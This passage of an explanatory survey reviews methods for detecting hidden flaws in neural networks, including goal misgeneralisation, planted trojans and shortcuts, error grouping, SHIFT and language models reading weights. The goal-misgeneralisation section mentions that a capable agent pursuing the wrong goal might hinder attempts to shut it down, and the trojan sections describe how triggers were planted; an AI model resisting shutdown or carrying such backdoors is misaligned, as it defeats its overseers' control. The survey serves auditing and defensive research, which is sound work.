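Language models can pass on preferences in a similar way. Li and colleagues instructed a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 to prefer cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A second copy trained on those numbers named the cat as its favourite animal in 91.1% of answers, compared with 2.9% for a copy trained on numbers from a model without the preference. The cause may be different in language models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* attributes the effect to a constant vector added to the hidden layers, and reports that training only such constants taught a digit classifier nothing. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) instead attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adjusts only small added matrices.

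The digit experiment shows an extreme difference between capacity and evidence. The extra outputs depended on what the teacher had learned, but nobody could have guessed from three numbers per noise image that the teacher recognised digits. The student could use them only because it started with the teacher's initial weights. These included the weights that turn the hidden layer into ten logits, which did not change when the student was trained to match the extra outputs.

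### Sorting the mistakes of object detectors

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score, so mistakes about what an object is can be separated from mistakes about where it is. The usual measure of accuracy in position is overlap, the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A detection normally counts as correct if its class is right and its overlap is at least 0.5.

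*Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors* (Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai, 2012) sorted the false detections of two systems into four groups. For one system's animal detectors, 63% of the most confident false detections were other animals, 22% were badly placed or duplicate boxes, 6% were other objects, and 9% were background. For its person detector, half were badly placed or duplicate boxes. The animal and person detectors need different repairs, which their overall accuracy wouldn't show. The other system's bottle detector often mistook people for bottles because their outlines are similar.

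*TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to missed objects. Its program needs only the detector's output and the right answers, and sorts errors into six types.

| Error | Overlap with a real object | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | at least 0.5 | wrong |
| Localisation | 0.1 to 0.5 | right |
| Both | 0.1 to 0.5 | wrong |
| Duplicate | at least 0.5, but a more confident box has already found the object | right |
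| Background | at most 0.1 | any |
| Missed | no box explains the missing object | none |

To measure how much each type of error matters, the program starts from the original output, corrects all the errors of that type, and records how much the detector's overall score rises. An earlier tool corrected the types one after another, which made whatever it corrected last look more important. Background errors came near the end, and their apparent importance fell sharply when Bolya and colleagues corrected them earlier.

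In the stop-sign example, a box around the stop sign with the class "speed limit" would be a classification error. A box around the speed limit sign behind it would be a correct detection, and the detector's only error would be missing the stop sign. A classifier that outputs only a label would output "speed limit" in both cases.

However, the types describe the faulty output rather than its cause inside the detector. Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022), in *What's in the Black Box?*, traced missed objects through the stages of two detectors, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet. TIDE classified about 40% of the misses as involving bad localisation, but the part of the detector that adjusts the boxes caused at most 2.5% of the misses. The part that assigns classes and confidence scores caused 77.5% of them in one detector and 94% in the other.

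A detector produces many overlapping boxes and then deletes all but the most confident one. If a badly placed box has a higher confidence score than a well-placed one, the detector deletes the good box. The output then contains a badly placed box even though the detector had found the right position. Someone who relied on the output would try to improve how the detector places boxes rather than how it scores them, which is where the fault lies.

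The causes also changed with the setting. In photographs of objects that people had turned to unusual angles, the detectors mostly confused one class with another. In pictures from robots exploring underground, mistaking objects for background caused 82.8% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 94.6% of RetinaNet's. A breakdown of errors on a standard benchmark may therefore be a poor guide to why a detector will fail elsewhere.

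### Comparing two systems that give only labels

When two systems return nothing but labels, we can still ask whether they fail on the same inputs. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, call this error consistency. For each input, they record whether each system was right or wrong. The observed agreement, c_obs, is the share of inputs on which both were right or both were wrong. Two systems with accuracies p₁ and p₂ would agree by chance on a share of

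c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

and error consistency is the part of the remaining room for agreement that they fill:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

For example, two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time should agree on 82% of inputs even if their errors are unrelated. If they agree on 91%, κ is 0.5. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same inputs.

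The researchers applied this to the images that set shape against texture. Human observers had an average κ of 0.331 with one another, but only 0.068 with ResNet-50. CORnet-S, a network built to resemble the primate visual system, scored 0.066 with humans. Its κ with ResNet-50 was 0.711, so the two networks made largely the same mistakes despite their different designs. AlexNet, from 2012, was slightly closer to people than either, at 0.080.

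A low κ is better evidence that two systems use different strategies than a high κ is that they use the same one. Systems that use the same strategy should find the same images hard, so their errors should overlap. But different strategies can produce the same outputs. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of two sorting programs that work in different ways and always return the same list. Two networks may also fail on the same image because it is blurred or mislabeled.

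A low κ needs careful interpretation when accuracies differ. If one system is right 95% of the time and the other 60%, they must disagree on at least 35% of inputs, so κ can't exceed 0.15 however similar they are otherwise. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) also show in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that κ is noisy, with plausible values spanning a range of about 0.2 even with 400 images. When they added such ranges to well-known comparisons, the gap between people and networks remained, but many reported differences between networks could have been due to chance.

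They also give κ a more intuitive meaning. If two systems are equally accurate, κ is the proportion of answers that one would have to copy from the other, while answering the rest independently, to produce the observed agreement.

Error consistency discards the identity of the wrong answer. If one network calls a stop sign a speed limit and another calls it a balloon, the measure counts this as agreement because both are wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, replace the observed agreement with the average of

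Σ p₁(o) p₂(o)

where the sum runs over the possible answers o and p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities. This is the chance that the models would give the same answer if each picked one at random according to its probabilities. They adjust the chance agreement to match. Two models that choose the same wrong answer now count as more alike than two that choose different ones. This makes sense, because on a question with ten options, two models that err independently and pick evenly among the wrong answers would choose the same one only a ninth of the time.

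Goel and colleagues found that language models at the time made more similar mistakes as they became more capable. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even when the researchers controlled for accuracy. A judge that shares a model's mistakes will tend to accept them, so its approval is weak evidence that the model's answer is right.

### Incompetence or another goal

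An agent's outputs are actions, and a failed series of actions can reveal more than a single wrong label. *2-D Robustness*, a short note that grew out of work on the paper *Risks from Learned Optimization*, distinguishes two ways a trained agent can do badly in a new situation: it may become confused and achieve nothing, or it may skilfully achieve something other than what its training was meant to teach. According to the note, skilful pursuit of the wrong goal is generally more dangerous, because a capable agent might, for example, hinder attempts to shut it down. Making an agent more competent in new situations is therefore not always an improvement.

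In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues published the best-known experiments on this, under the name goal misgeneralisation. They trained an agent on a video game in which it had to run and jump through obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end, still avoiding the obstacles. In another game, the agent had to open chests with keys. After training in levels where keys were scarce, it kept collecting keys in levels with plenty of them, even when it had more than it could use.

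If the researchers had recorded only whether the agent collected the coin, they could not have distinguished these failures from clumsiness. The agent's path through the level makes the distinction possible, because a clumsy agent would be very unlikely to clear every obstacle on the way to the wrong place. But the path doesn't identify the goal exactly, since the agent may have learned to reach the end wall, to move right, or to reach whatever lies beyond the last obstacle.

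The distinction is harder to apply to classifiers. In the stop-sign example, misreading the shape looks like incompetence, and following the sticker rule looks like competently applying the wrong rule. But in the discussion below *2-D Robustness*, three readers disagree about how to describe a classifier's failure on an altered image, and the label it outputs is consistent with all three descriptions. One reader regards the error as a failure of capability, since a classifier doesn't pursue anything. Another asks why it isn't a failure of the objective, if the objective was to classify pandas accurately. A third points out that the network may be using patterns that worked well on its training images.

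A deeper objection, which also applies to agents, is that actions depend on both what an agent wants and what it believes, so different combinations of the two can produce the same actions. An agent that runs past the coin may want to reach the wall, or may want the coin and mistake the wall for it.

Suppose a coin is in one of two boxes, and two agents each open the box with the higher product of probability and value. The first agent believes the coin is on the left with probability 0.8 and values it at 1 in either box. The second thinks both boxes are equally likely, but values the coin at 1.6 if it is on the left and 0.4 if it is on the right. Both agents calculate 0.8 for the left box and 0.2 for the right, so both open the left box. If the second agent values every prize 1.6 times as much as the first does when the coin is on the left, and 0.4 times as much when it is on the right,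 the two will make the same choices between any bets on the coin's position.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann made a more general version of this argument in 2018. They described an agent as a reward together with a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour. A planner that maximises a reward behaves exactly like one that minimises the opposite reward. Any behaviour is also perfectly rational for an agent rewarded for exactly that behaviour. They argued that preferring simple explanations doesn't identify the right combination of reward and planner, because some of these absurd combinations are as simple as the sensible one.

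A reply in the same discussion is that this rules out inference from behaviour alone, but people nearly always know more than how the agent behaved. They can retrain the agent briefly or, if it is a language model, change its instructions. If a few examples are enough to make the agent collect coins wherever they are, it could probably already see and reach them, so inability was not why it ran past them. The test is sensible, but it assumes that a few examples can't teach a new skill. The theorem that recovers a world model from an agent's choices avoids the problem differently, because the observer sets the agent's goals.

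### A typical face and the highest-scoring face

A related dispute concerns which output to examine. In a debate over whether AI systems could learn human values, some people pointed to programs that generate photographs of faces. Nobody could write down all the rules for a face, but the generated faces don't lack noses or any other obvious feature. Critics replied that one should instead ask for the most face-like image possible. Adjusting an image to maximise a classifier's score for "face" tends to produce a nightmarish pattern, as in class visualisation without a strong prior.

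Defenders of the comparison answered that face generators don't maximise anything of the kind. They produce samples, which are about as varied as the photographs the generators learned from. One popular generator turns a list of random numbers into a face. When one defender set all the numbers to zero, their most probable value, the generator produced an ordinary face.

Bayes' rule shows how both observations can be true:

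p(x | face) ∝ p(face | x) p(x)

A classifier's score reflects only p(face | x), while a generator's samples follow p(x | face), so they also depend on p(x), how common the image x is. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.99 and a swirl of eyes a probability of 0.9999, but the swirl is a billion times rarer. A search for the highest-scoring image would find the swirl, but a good generator would produce the photograph about a billion times as often.

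The generated faces are therefore good evidence that a network can learn what faces look like, but weak evidence about a separate classifier's score. How much a classifier's extreme scores matter depends on how people use it. A face-detecting camera will probably never encounter the swirl, so its extreme scores matter little in practice. A reward model's extreme scores matter more, because training a language model on them is effectively a search for high-scoring answers, including ones people wouldn't normally write.

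Developers can limit the search by penalising answers that the original language model would be unlikely to write. Image generators often do something similar by combining a model of ordinary images with a classifier's score. The critics accept that this produces realistic faces, but attribute much of the success to the model of ordinary images. They also object that penalising unlikely answers would rule out good answers that are unlike anything written before. To separate the two contributions, one critic proposed training an image generator on pictures without faces, then using a face classifier to guide it. The critic predicted that good faces would be very hard or impossible to get.

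## Which methods find a flaw that nobody had named?

Almost half of the students in the LIME study of wolves and huskies had thought of snow before they saw an explanation. An auditor with an unfamiliar classifier usually has no such idea of what to look for, so a tool that is good at confirming suspected shortcuts can still be useless to them. Many tools have this limitation. A saliency map can highlight a hospital tag only if the scan has one, and concept activation vectors test only the concepts that someone has chosen.

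Measuring how well a method finds unnamed flaws is hard on ordinary classifiers because nobody has a complete list of their flaws. When a method reports nothing, it may have missed a flaw, or there may be none to find. Researchers therefore plant a flaw, check that the network relies on it, and count how often an investigator who hasn't been told about the flaw finds it.

False alarms matter just as much. Suppose 10 of 100 classifiers contain a shortcut, and a tool flags 8 of those 10 but also 45 of the 90 sound ones. Only 8 of its 53 alarms, or 15%, are correct, which is hardly better than the 10% expected from picking classifiers at random.

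### Tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts in classifiers of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs by giving the training images of one class a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. To check that a network relied on its shortcut, they added the shortcut to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as flawed if more than 85% of these images switched to the class trained with the shortcut, and as sound if fewer than 10% switched, whichever of the three shortcuts was added.

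They then compared attribution maps using a measure of visual similarity on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. The table gives results for the tag on hand X-rays. The "ideal map" highlights only the tag.

| Method | Flawed network and ideal map, tag present | Sound network and ideal map, tag present | Flawed and sound networks, no tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
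| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the flawed network relied on it, but they also highlighted it when a sound network did not use it, and plain gradients did so almost as strongly. A bright tag is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut. All the attribution methods did poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

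The last column represents an auditor who has only untagged scans. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give this auditor no warning. That is clearly right for guided backpropagation, since the two networks' maps look alike. The plain gradient maps differ between the networks, but this helps little because an auditor would not normally have a sound network for comparison, and nothing in a map of an untagged scan points to a tag.

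The researchers also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some had been told about possible shortcuts. One group saw SmoothGrad maps, which average gradient maps over noisy copies of an image. Others saw either concept activation scores, the training images that most influenced a prediction, or only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

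| Explanation | Sound, not told | Flawed, not told | Sound, told | Flawed, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

No method led people who had not been told about shortcuts to reject the flawed classifier. Among those who had been told, only the group with concept activation scores rejected it. People who had not been told still rated the flawed classifier lower with any of the explanations (3) than without one (4), a statistically significant difference. SmoothGrad and concept activation seem to have made them somewhat doubtful, but those who saw the influential training images gave sound and flawed classifiers the same middling rating.

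*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different measure for the same situation, which can be used to compare all types of explanation. Its conclusions are more optimistic that some of them can reveal an unknown shortcut.

### Trojans that people can recognise

A trojan is a planted rule that makes a network give a particular wrong label whenever a certain trigger appears. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, put 12 trojans into a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For four of them, the trigger was a small picture pasted onto the image, such as a smiley face that made the network label any image "bullfrog". For another four, it was a style in which the image was repainted, such as jaguar fur. For the last four, it was an ordinary object in the photograph, such as a fork, which made the network choose the label "cicada".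 The researchers altered only one training image in 3,000 for each pasted-picture or style trojan. The network's accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points, so an ordinary accuracy test would have shown little sign of the trojans.

The researchers first ran 16 attribution methods on images that contained the pasted trigger, an advantage that an auditor wouldn't have. Most of the methods still struggled to locate the trigger better than a simple edge detector did.

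They then tested nine methods that build a trigger from scratch, without needing examples of it, mostly by searching for an image or patch that pushes the network towards the target class. For each method, 100 people used the resulting pictures to choose the trigger from eight options. With the best method, people chose correctly 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. No method successfully revealed the style triggers. Visualising hidden units worked less well than visualising the output for the target class, perhaps because a trigger activates many units together and each unit also responds to other things.

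One way this test is easier than an audit is that the right answer is always among the options. Someone who would never have thought of a fork may still recognise one in a blurry picture when "fork" is on the list. Casper and colleagues add that planted trojans tend to be unusually strong associations, so natural flaws may be harder to find.

In a later competition, entrants tried to name the secret triggers of four more trojans in the same network, this time without a list of options. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes five entries.

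| Class produced | Secret trigger | Entries that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Lawn mower | spoon | 5 of 5 |
| Drum | carrot | 3 of 5 |
| Coho salmon | chair | 4 of 5 |
| Punching bag | potted plant | 3 of 5 |

Two entries found all four, even though the triggers worked on only 18 to 40% of images. One, TextCAVs, turns words into concept activation vectors, so nobody has to collect pictures for each concept. It took a long list of candidate words from a language model and looked for words that the network was sensitive to but an ordinary ImageNet network was not. The other entry also used an ordinary network for comparison, but an auditor rarely has a clean version of the classifier and would not know in advance that something was wrong with "lawn mower". Triggers based on style were still hard to find.

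Other competitions have set an easier task. According to *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026), entrants in the earliest rounds of the TrojAI series mainly had to determine whether a network contained a trojan. Given a correct "yes", a developer knows to distrust the network but not which inputs to avoid.

### Grouping a classifier's mistakes

If a flaw has already caused errors in labelled data, an investigator can look for what those errors have in common. For example, some classifiers detect a collapsed lung partly by the drain that doctors insert to treat it, so they tend to miss untreated patients. A program that groups the missed scans might reveal that none shows a drain.

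Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, do this in three steps.

1. Convert each input into an embedding, using a separate network that places images and text in the same space, so that a picture of snow lies near the word "snow".
2. Divide the inputs into groups that are similar in three ways at once: their embeddings, their true labels and the classifier's predictions. Some groups will then consist mainly of one kind of mistake.
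3. Find the phrases whose embeddings best match each group that has many errors.

Researchers tested Domino in 1,235 settings built from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each, a classifier did badly on a known group of examples because the group was rare, its labels contained mistakes, or the classifier relied on something that usually accompanied the right answer. Domino found the group in 36% of the settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and gave its exact name in 35%.

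A person still has to draw the right conclusion from a group of pictures. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this with 15 computer science students and a network that detects objects in photographs. They studied naturally occurring errors rather than planting a flaw. Each student saw 12 groups of 20 pictures and wrote down where the network seemed to fail, for instance on "broccoli on pizza". The researchers then collected other pictures that matched the description, and counted the student's hypothesis as correct if the network's accuracy on these was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object.

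| How the pictures were grouped | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot, a similar method | 49% |
| Random mistakes | 35% |

Only the difference between Domino and random mistakes was statistically significant. A hypothesis could fit the pictures in a group well and still be wrong about the network. When at least 15 of the 20 pictures fitted a student's description, the hypothesis was correct 60% of the time, about the same as for all the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this is because the programs look for errors. A program may collect the few snowy stop signs that a network missed and leave out the many that it recognised, which would lead a student to conclude wrongly that the network fails in snow. Students also often disagreed, and all three who saw the same group gave the same explanation for only a quarter of the groups.

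Newer methods try to include the missing check. *GH-ESD* (2025) has a language model propose reasons for failure, then tests them statistically against the errors. Such methods are difficult to compare without planted flaws because there is no true list of groups to find, as *HiBug2* (2025) points out. *HiBug2* also reports that repairing one group of errors improved accuracy on overlapping groups, so several groups may result from the same flaw.

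Error grouping can be done without access to a network's weights, but only if the network makes errors on labelled data. In HappyFaces, a network that classifies pictures by the word gets every labelled picture right, which leaves no errors to group.

### Two classifiers that agree on every available input

In 2024 Samuel Marks stated this difficulty as a general problem. Suppose two classifiers give the same output on every available input, but one follows the intended rule and the other follows a rule that will fail on later inputs. The task is to tell which is which before that failure happens.

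Comparing the classifiers' outputs on the available inputs doesn't help, whether those outputs are labels or something richer. Marks proposed looking at how each classifier arrives at its answers. In the easier version of the problem, investigators may also use unlabelled inputs on which the two classifiers disagree. In the harder version, they have no such inputs from the task. HappyFaces is similar to the easier version because it includes unlabelled conflicting pictures.

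For faces and words, where anyone can tell the right answer, people can make a conflicting input and see what the classifier does. Marks has in mind cases like the diamond in the vault, where this test doesn't work because people can't tell the right answer.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), by Marks and colleagues, tests a partial solution called SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming). The task is to decide from a short biography whether someone is a professor or a nurse. In the training data, every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so a classifier can get every answer right from gender alone. A second dataset has equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses, and the researchers used it only to evaluate SHIFT and compare it with alternatives.

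The classifier was a linear head trained on the hidden layers of Pythia-70M, a small language model. It mostly learned gender. On the balanced set, its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession only 61.9%.

1. Use sparse autoencoders to break the hidden layers down into features, and estimate how much each feature contributes to the classifier's accuracy on the training biographies. This left 67 important features.
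2. Have a person interpret each feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly and checking which words become more or less likely when it is removed.
3. Set to zero every feature that has nothing to do with the task. The researchers removed 55 of the 67, including features that promote words associated with women.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased biographies with those features still removed.

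The table gives results on the balanced set. If a classifier ignores gender, its predictions should match gender about 50% of the time. The worst group is the combination of profession and gender with the lowest accuracy.

| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
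| After removal and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT thus did almost as well as training on data that separated gender from profession. The autoencoders were essential because the researchers could interpret almost none of the individual hidden units. Even when they used the balanced labels to choose 55 units to remove, accuracy reached only 75.5%.

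It is unclear how much of this counts as discovery. The researchers never told the program about gender, and a person who read the 67 features would have noticed it. But the people who interpreted the features had designed the experiment and knew what was wrong. A blinded version, in which the readers knew only that the classifier was supposed to recognise professions, would be better evidence.

Another objection is that the passages used to interpret the features came from the Pile, a huge collection of general text that must include some male nurses and female professors. A gender classifier and a profession classifier would give different outputs on such passages, so if the interpretations depended on them, the experiment solved something closer to the easier version of the problem. Marks replied that the training biographies alone would probably have been enough, because a feature that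 responds to "she" and "her" is easy to recognise in them. The biographies couldn't strictly rule out a feature that responds to "she" only when the person is a nurse, but that would be a strange feature. The reply is convincing for pronouns, though Marks accepts that subtler features in larger models could be harder to identify. Repeating step 2 with only the biased biographies would settle the matter for this experiment.

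A more damaging criticism is that the task is too easy. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* reports that deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the training biographies gives a classifier with 93.7% accuracy and 89.2% on the worst group. Removing only the 10 features that the autoencoder finds just after the words enter the network gives 85.6%, not far below the 88.5% from removing all 55. SHIFT may therefore have done little more than delete gendered words indirectly. But deleting the words requires already knowing about the gender problem, whereas SHIFT can reveal it. The experiment doesn't show whether SHIFT would work for a shortcut that no list of words could capture.

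*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the same test on three language models with a newer way of choosing the features, and reported accuracies comparable to SHIFT's.

Marks expects the method to fail on the vault problem as it stands. A classifier that reports what people would believe might have a feature for "true according to smart humans", and a person reading the passages that activate it could hardly distinguish it from a feature for "true". Marks thinks the method has a better chance with a classifier that relies on tampered measurements, because its answers would have to depend on features about cameras. Those features would look suspicious in a classifier whose answers are supposed to depend on features about diamonds.

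### Agents that form and test hypotheses

Since 2024, researchers have used language models for more of this work. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes SAIA, an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. SAIA can get a vision model's score for any image, find the highest-scoring images in a collection, generate new images and edit existing ones. To test whether a suit detector gives higher scores to suits of a certain colour, for example, it can recolour the suit in a photograph and check whether the score changes.

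When the agent reaches a conclusion, another copy of the language model writes descriptions of pictures that should score high or low if the conclusion is right. An image generator produces the pictures, and the vision model scores them. If the two sets of scores aren't far enough apart, the agent resumes its investigation. It usually stops after two to four rounds. In one case, the agent concluded that a model recognised teddy bears by educational settings. It then found that pictures of children playing with the bears scored highest, and revised its hypothesis. UNBOX never tests its conclusions this way.

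Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 models with planted preferences of 18 kinds, such as a bird detector that scores birds lower when they are not on a beach. When the preference was strong, a language model given the right answers rated SAIA's descriptions above those of three simpler methods in about 60% of comparisons, a modest advantage given that 50% would mean no difference. SAIA's descriptions were less accurate for preferences that go against stereotypes, such as a detector that responds to aprons only when men wear them. The researchers suspect that the agent's own expectations limit the hypotheses it considers, which would be a serious weakness in a method for finding unexpected flaws.

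They also built ten models with two planted preferences each. Five required both, such as a bench that was wooden and on a beach, and SAIA found both preferences in four of these models. The other five accepted either one, and SAIA found both in only one model, probably because it stopped once it had found an explanation that worked. A tester who stops after one conflicting picture in HappyFaces can make the same mistake.

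The researchers say SAIA also found previously unreported dependencies in two widely used models. CLIP, which matches images with text, relies on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers and on traditional laboratories to recognise scientists. YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians, which could be dangerous if a car used it on a road without a crosswalk. The models' scores on newly generated images supported these findings, but an image generator may change other things along with the background. The benchmark's flaws were also somewhat artificial, because they were built in rather than produced by training. Each benchmark model combined a ready-made object detector with a second network that lowered its score when the attribute was missing.

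### Asking a language model to read the weights

An even more direct approach is to give a language model a network's weights and ask what the network does. In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues reported that GPT-6 Astra could do this for several small networks, for instance by naming the game a network had learned to play. They called this kind of reading and editing of weights "weight-space programming". GPT-6 Astra could not tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic, but it could when allowed to inspect their attention patterns, which show how the models combine information from different tokens.

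In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) trained image classifiers with about 125,000 weights, gave Claude Opus 5.5 every weight as plain text, and asked what the images showed or which data set they came from. Claude had no tools and could not run the classifiers.

| Training images | What the model named |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (vehicles and animals) | CIFAR-10, with 90–92% confidence |
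| Japanese characters | MNIST (handwritten digits), 80–85% |
| Fast food | CIFAR-10, 45–60% |
| Satellite images of land | animal photographs, 70% |

The satellite network was 99.57% accurate, so the wrong answer wasn't due to poor training. The model correctly found a feature for dark green that favoured one of the outputs, but it labelled that output "frog" when the correct label was "trees".

Two controls work much like planted flaws. In one, Ahmed changed the order of the labels in a CIFAR-10 network without affecting its accuracy. The model correctly grouped four outputs together, but it named them according to the usual order, so it called trucks and cars "horses" and "deer". It interpreted nine pairs of classes and got all of them wrong. In the other, Ahmed scrambled the weights so that the network's accuracy fell below chance. The model's confidence in CIFAR-10 dropped to 45%, but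 it didn't detect the scrambling.

The model was much better at calculations that involved only a few numbers. For one network, it inferred that training had stopped after about three updates. Networks of this kind keep running averages that start at 1 and retain 90% of their old value at each update, so values near 0.9³, or 0.729, indicate three updates. But when the model had to interpret what the numbers meant, it defaulted to familiar data sets. That makes it a poor detector of unknown flaws, because familiar answers are most likely to be wrong for unusual networks.

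Most of Ahmed's results come from single runs, and few readers of any kind could trace 125,000 weights by hand. Other experiments have been more favourable. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites one in which Claude Opus 5.5, also without tools, audited and repaired clinical networks, but these had only 433 weights. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026), the language model is allowed to write and run its own programs to analyse the weights, so it needs no mental arithmetic. *WeightBench* (2026) notes that some of the original experiments provided only the weights, while others also allowed code or limited feedback on the network's behaviour. A model that can run the network may succeed by testing it with inputs rather than just by reading its weights.

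### Access, results and cost

| Method | Access needed | Found | Missed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution maps | weights, and images with the flaw | visible tags and stripes | blur; flaws absent from the images | many false alarms |
| Concept activation | weights, and examples of each concept | tags and stripes, when tested for | blur; concepts nobody tested | collecting examples |
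| Building triggers | weights; for the best entries, also a clean network | four of four secret triggers, for two entries | style triggers | a new search for each class |
| Error grouping (Domino) | outputs and labelled data | 36% of known groups | flaws that cause no errors in the data | labels; checking each hypothesis |
| SHIFT | weights and sparse autoencoders | features for gender | no test on a hidden flaw | training autoencoders; reading 67 features |
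| Agent (SAIA) | a score for any image | both joint cues in 4 of 5 models | one of two alternative cues in 4 of 5 models | repeated image generation |
| Reading weights | weights only | groups of related outputs | unfamiliar data; reordered labels | checking confident answers |

These results can't be used to rank the methods, because the tests gave investigators different amounts of help. Entrants in the trojan competition knew that the network had been tampered with, SAIA always received a model with a planted preference, and the people who ran SHIFT knew about gender from the start. Of the studies in the table, only Adebayo and colleagues' study systematically measured false alarms on sound networks. For the other methods, we don't know how often an auditor would mistakenly find a plausible flaw in a sound classifier.
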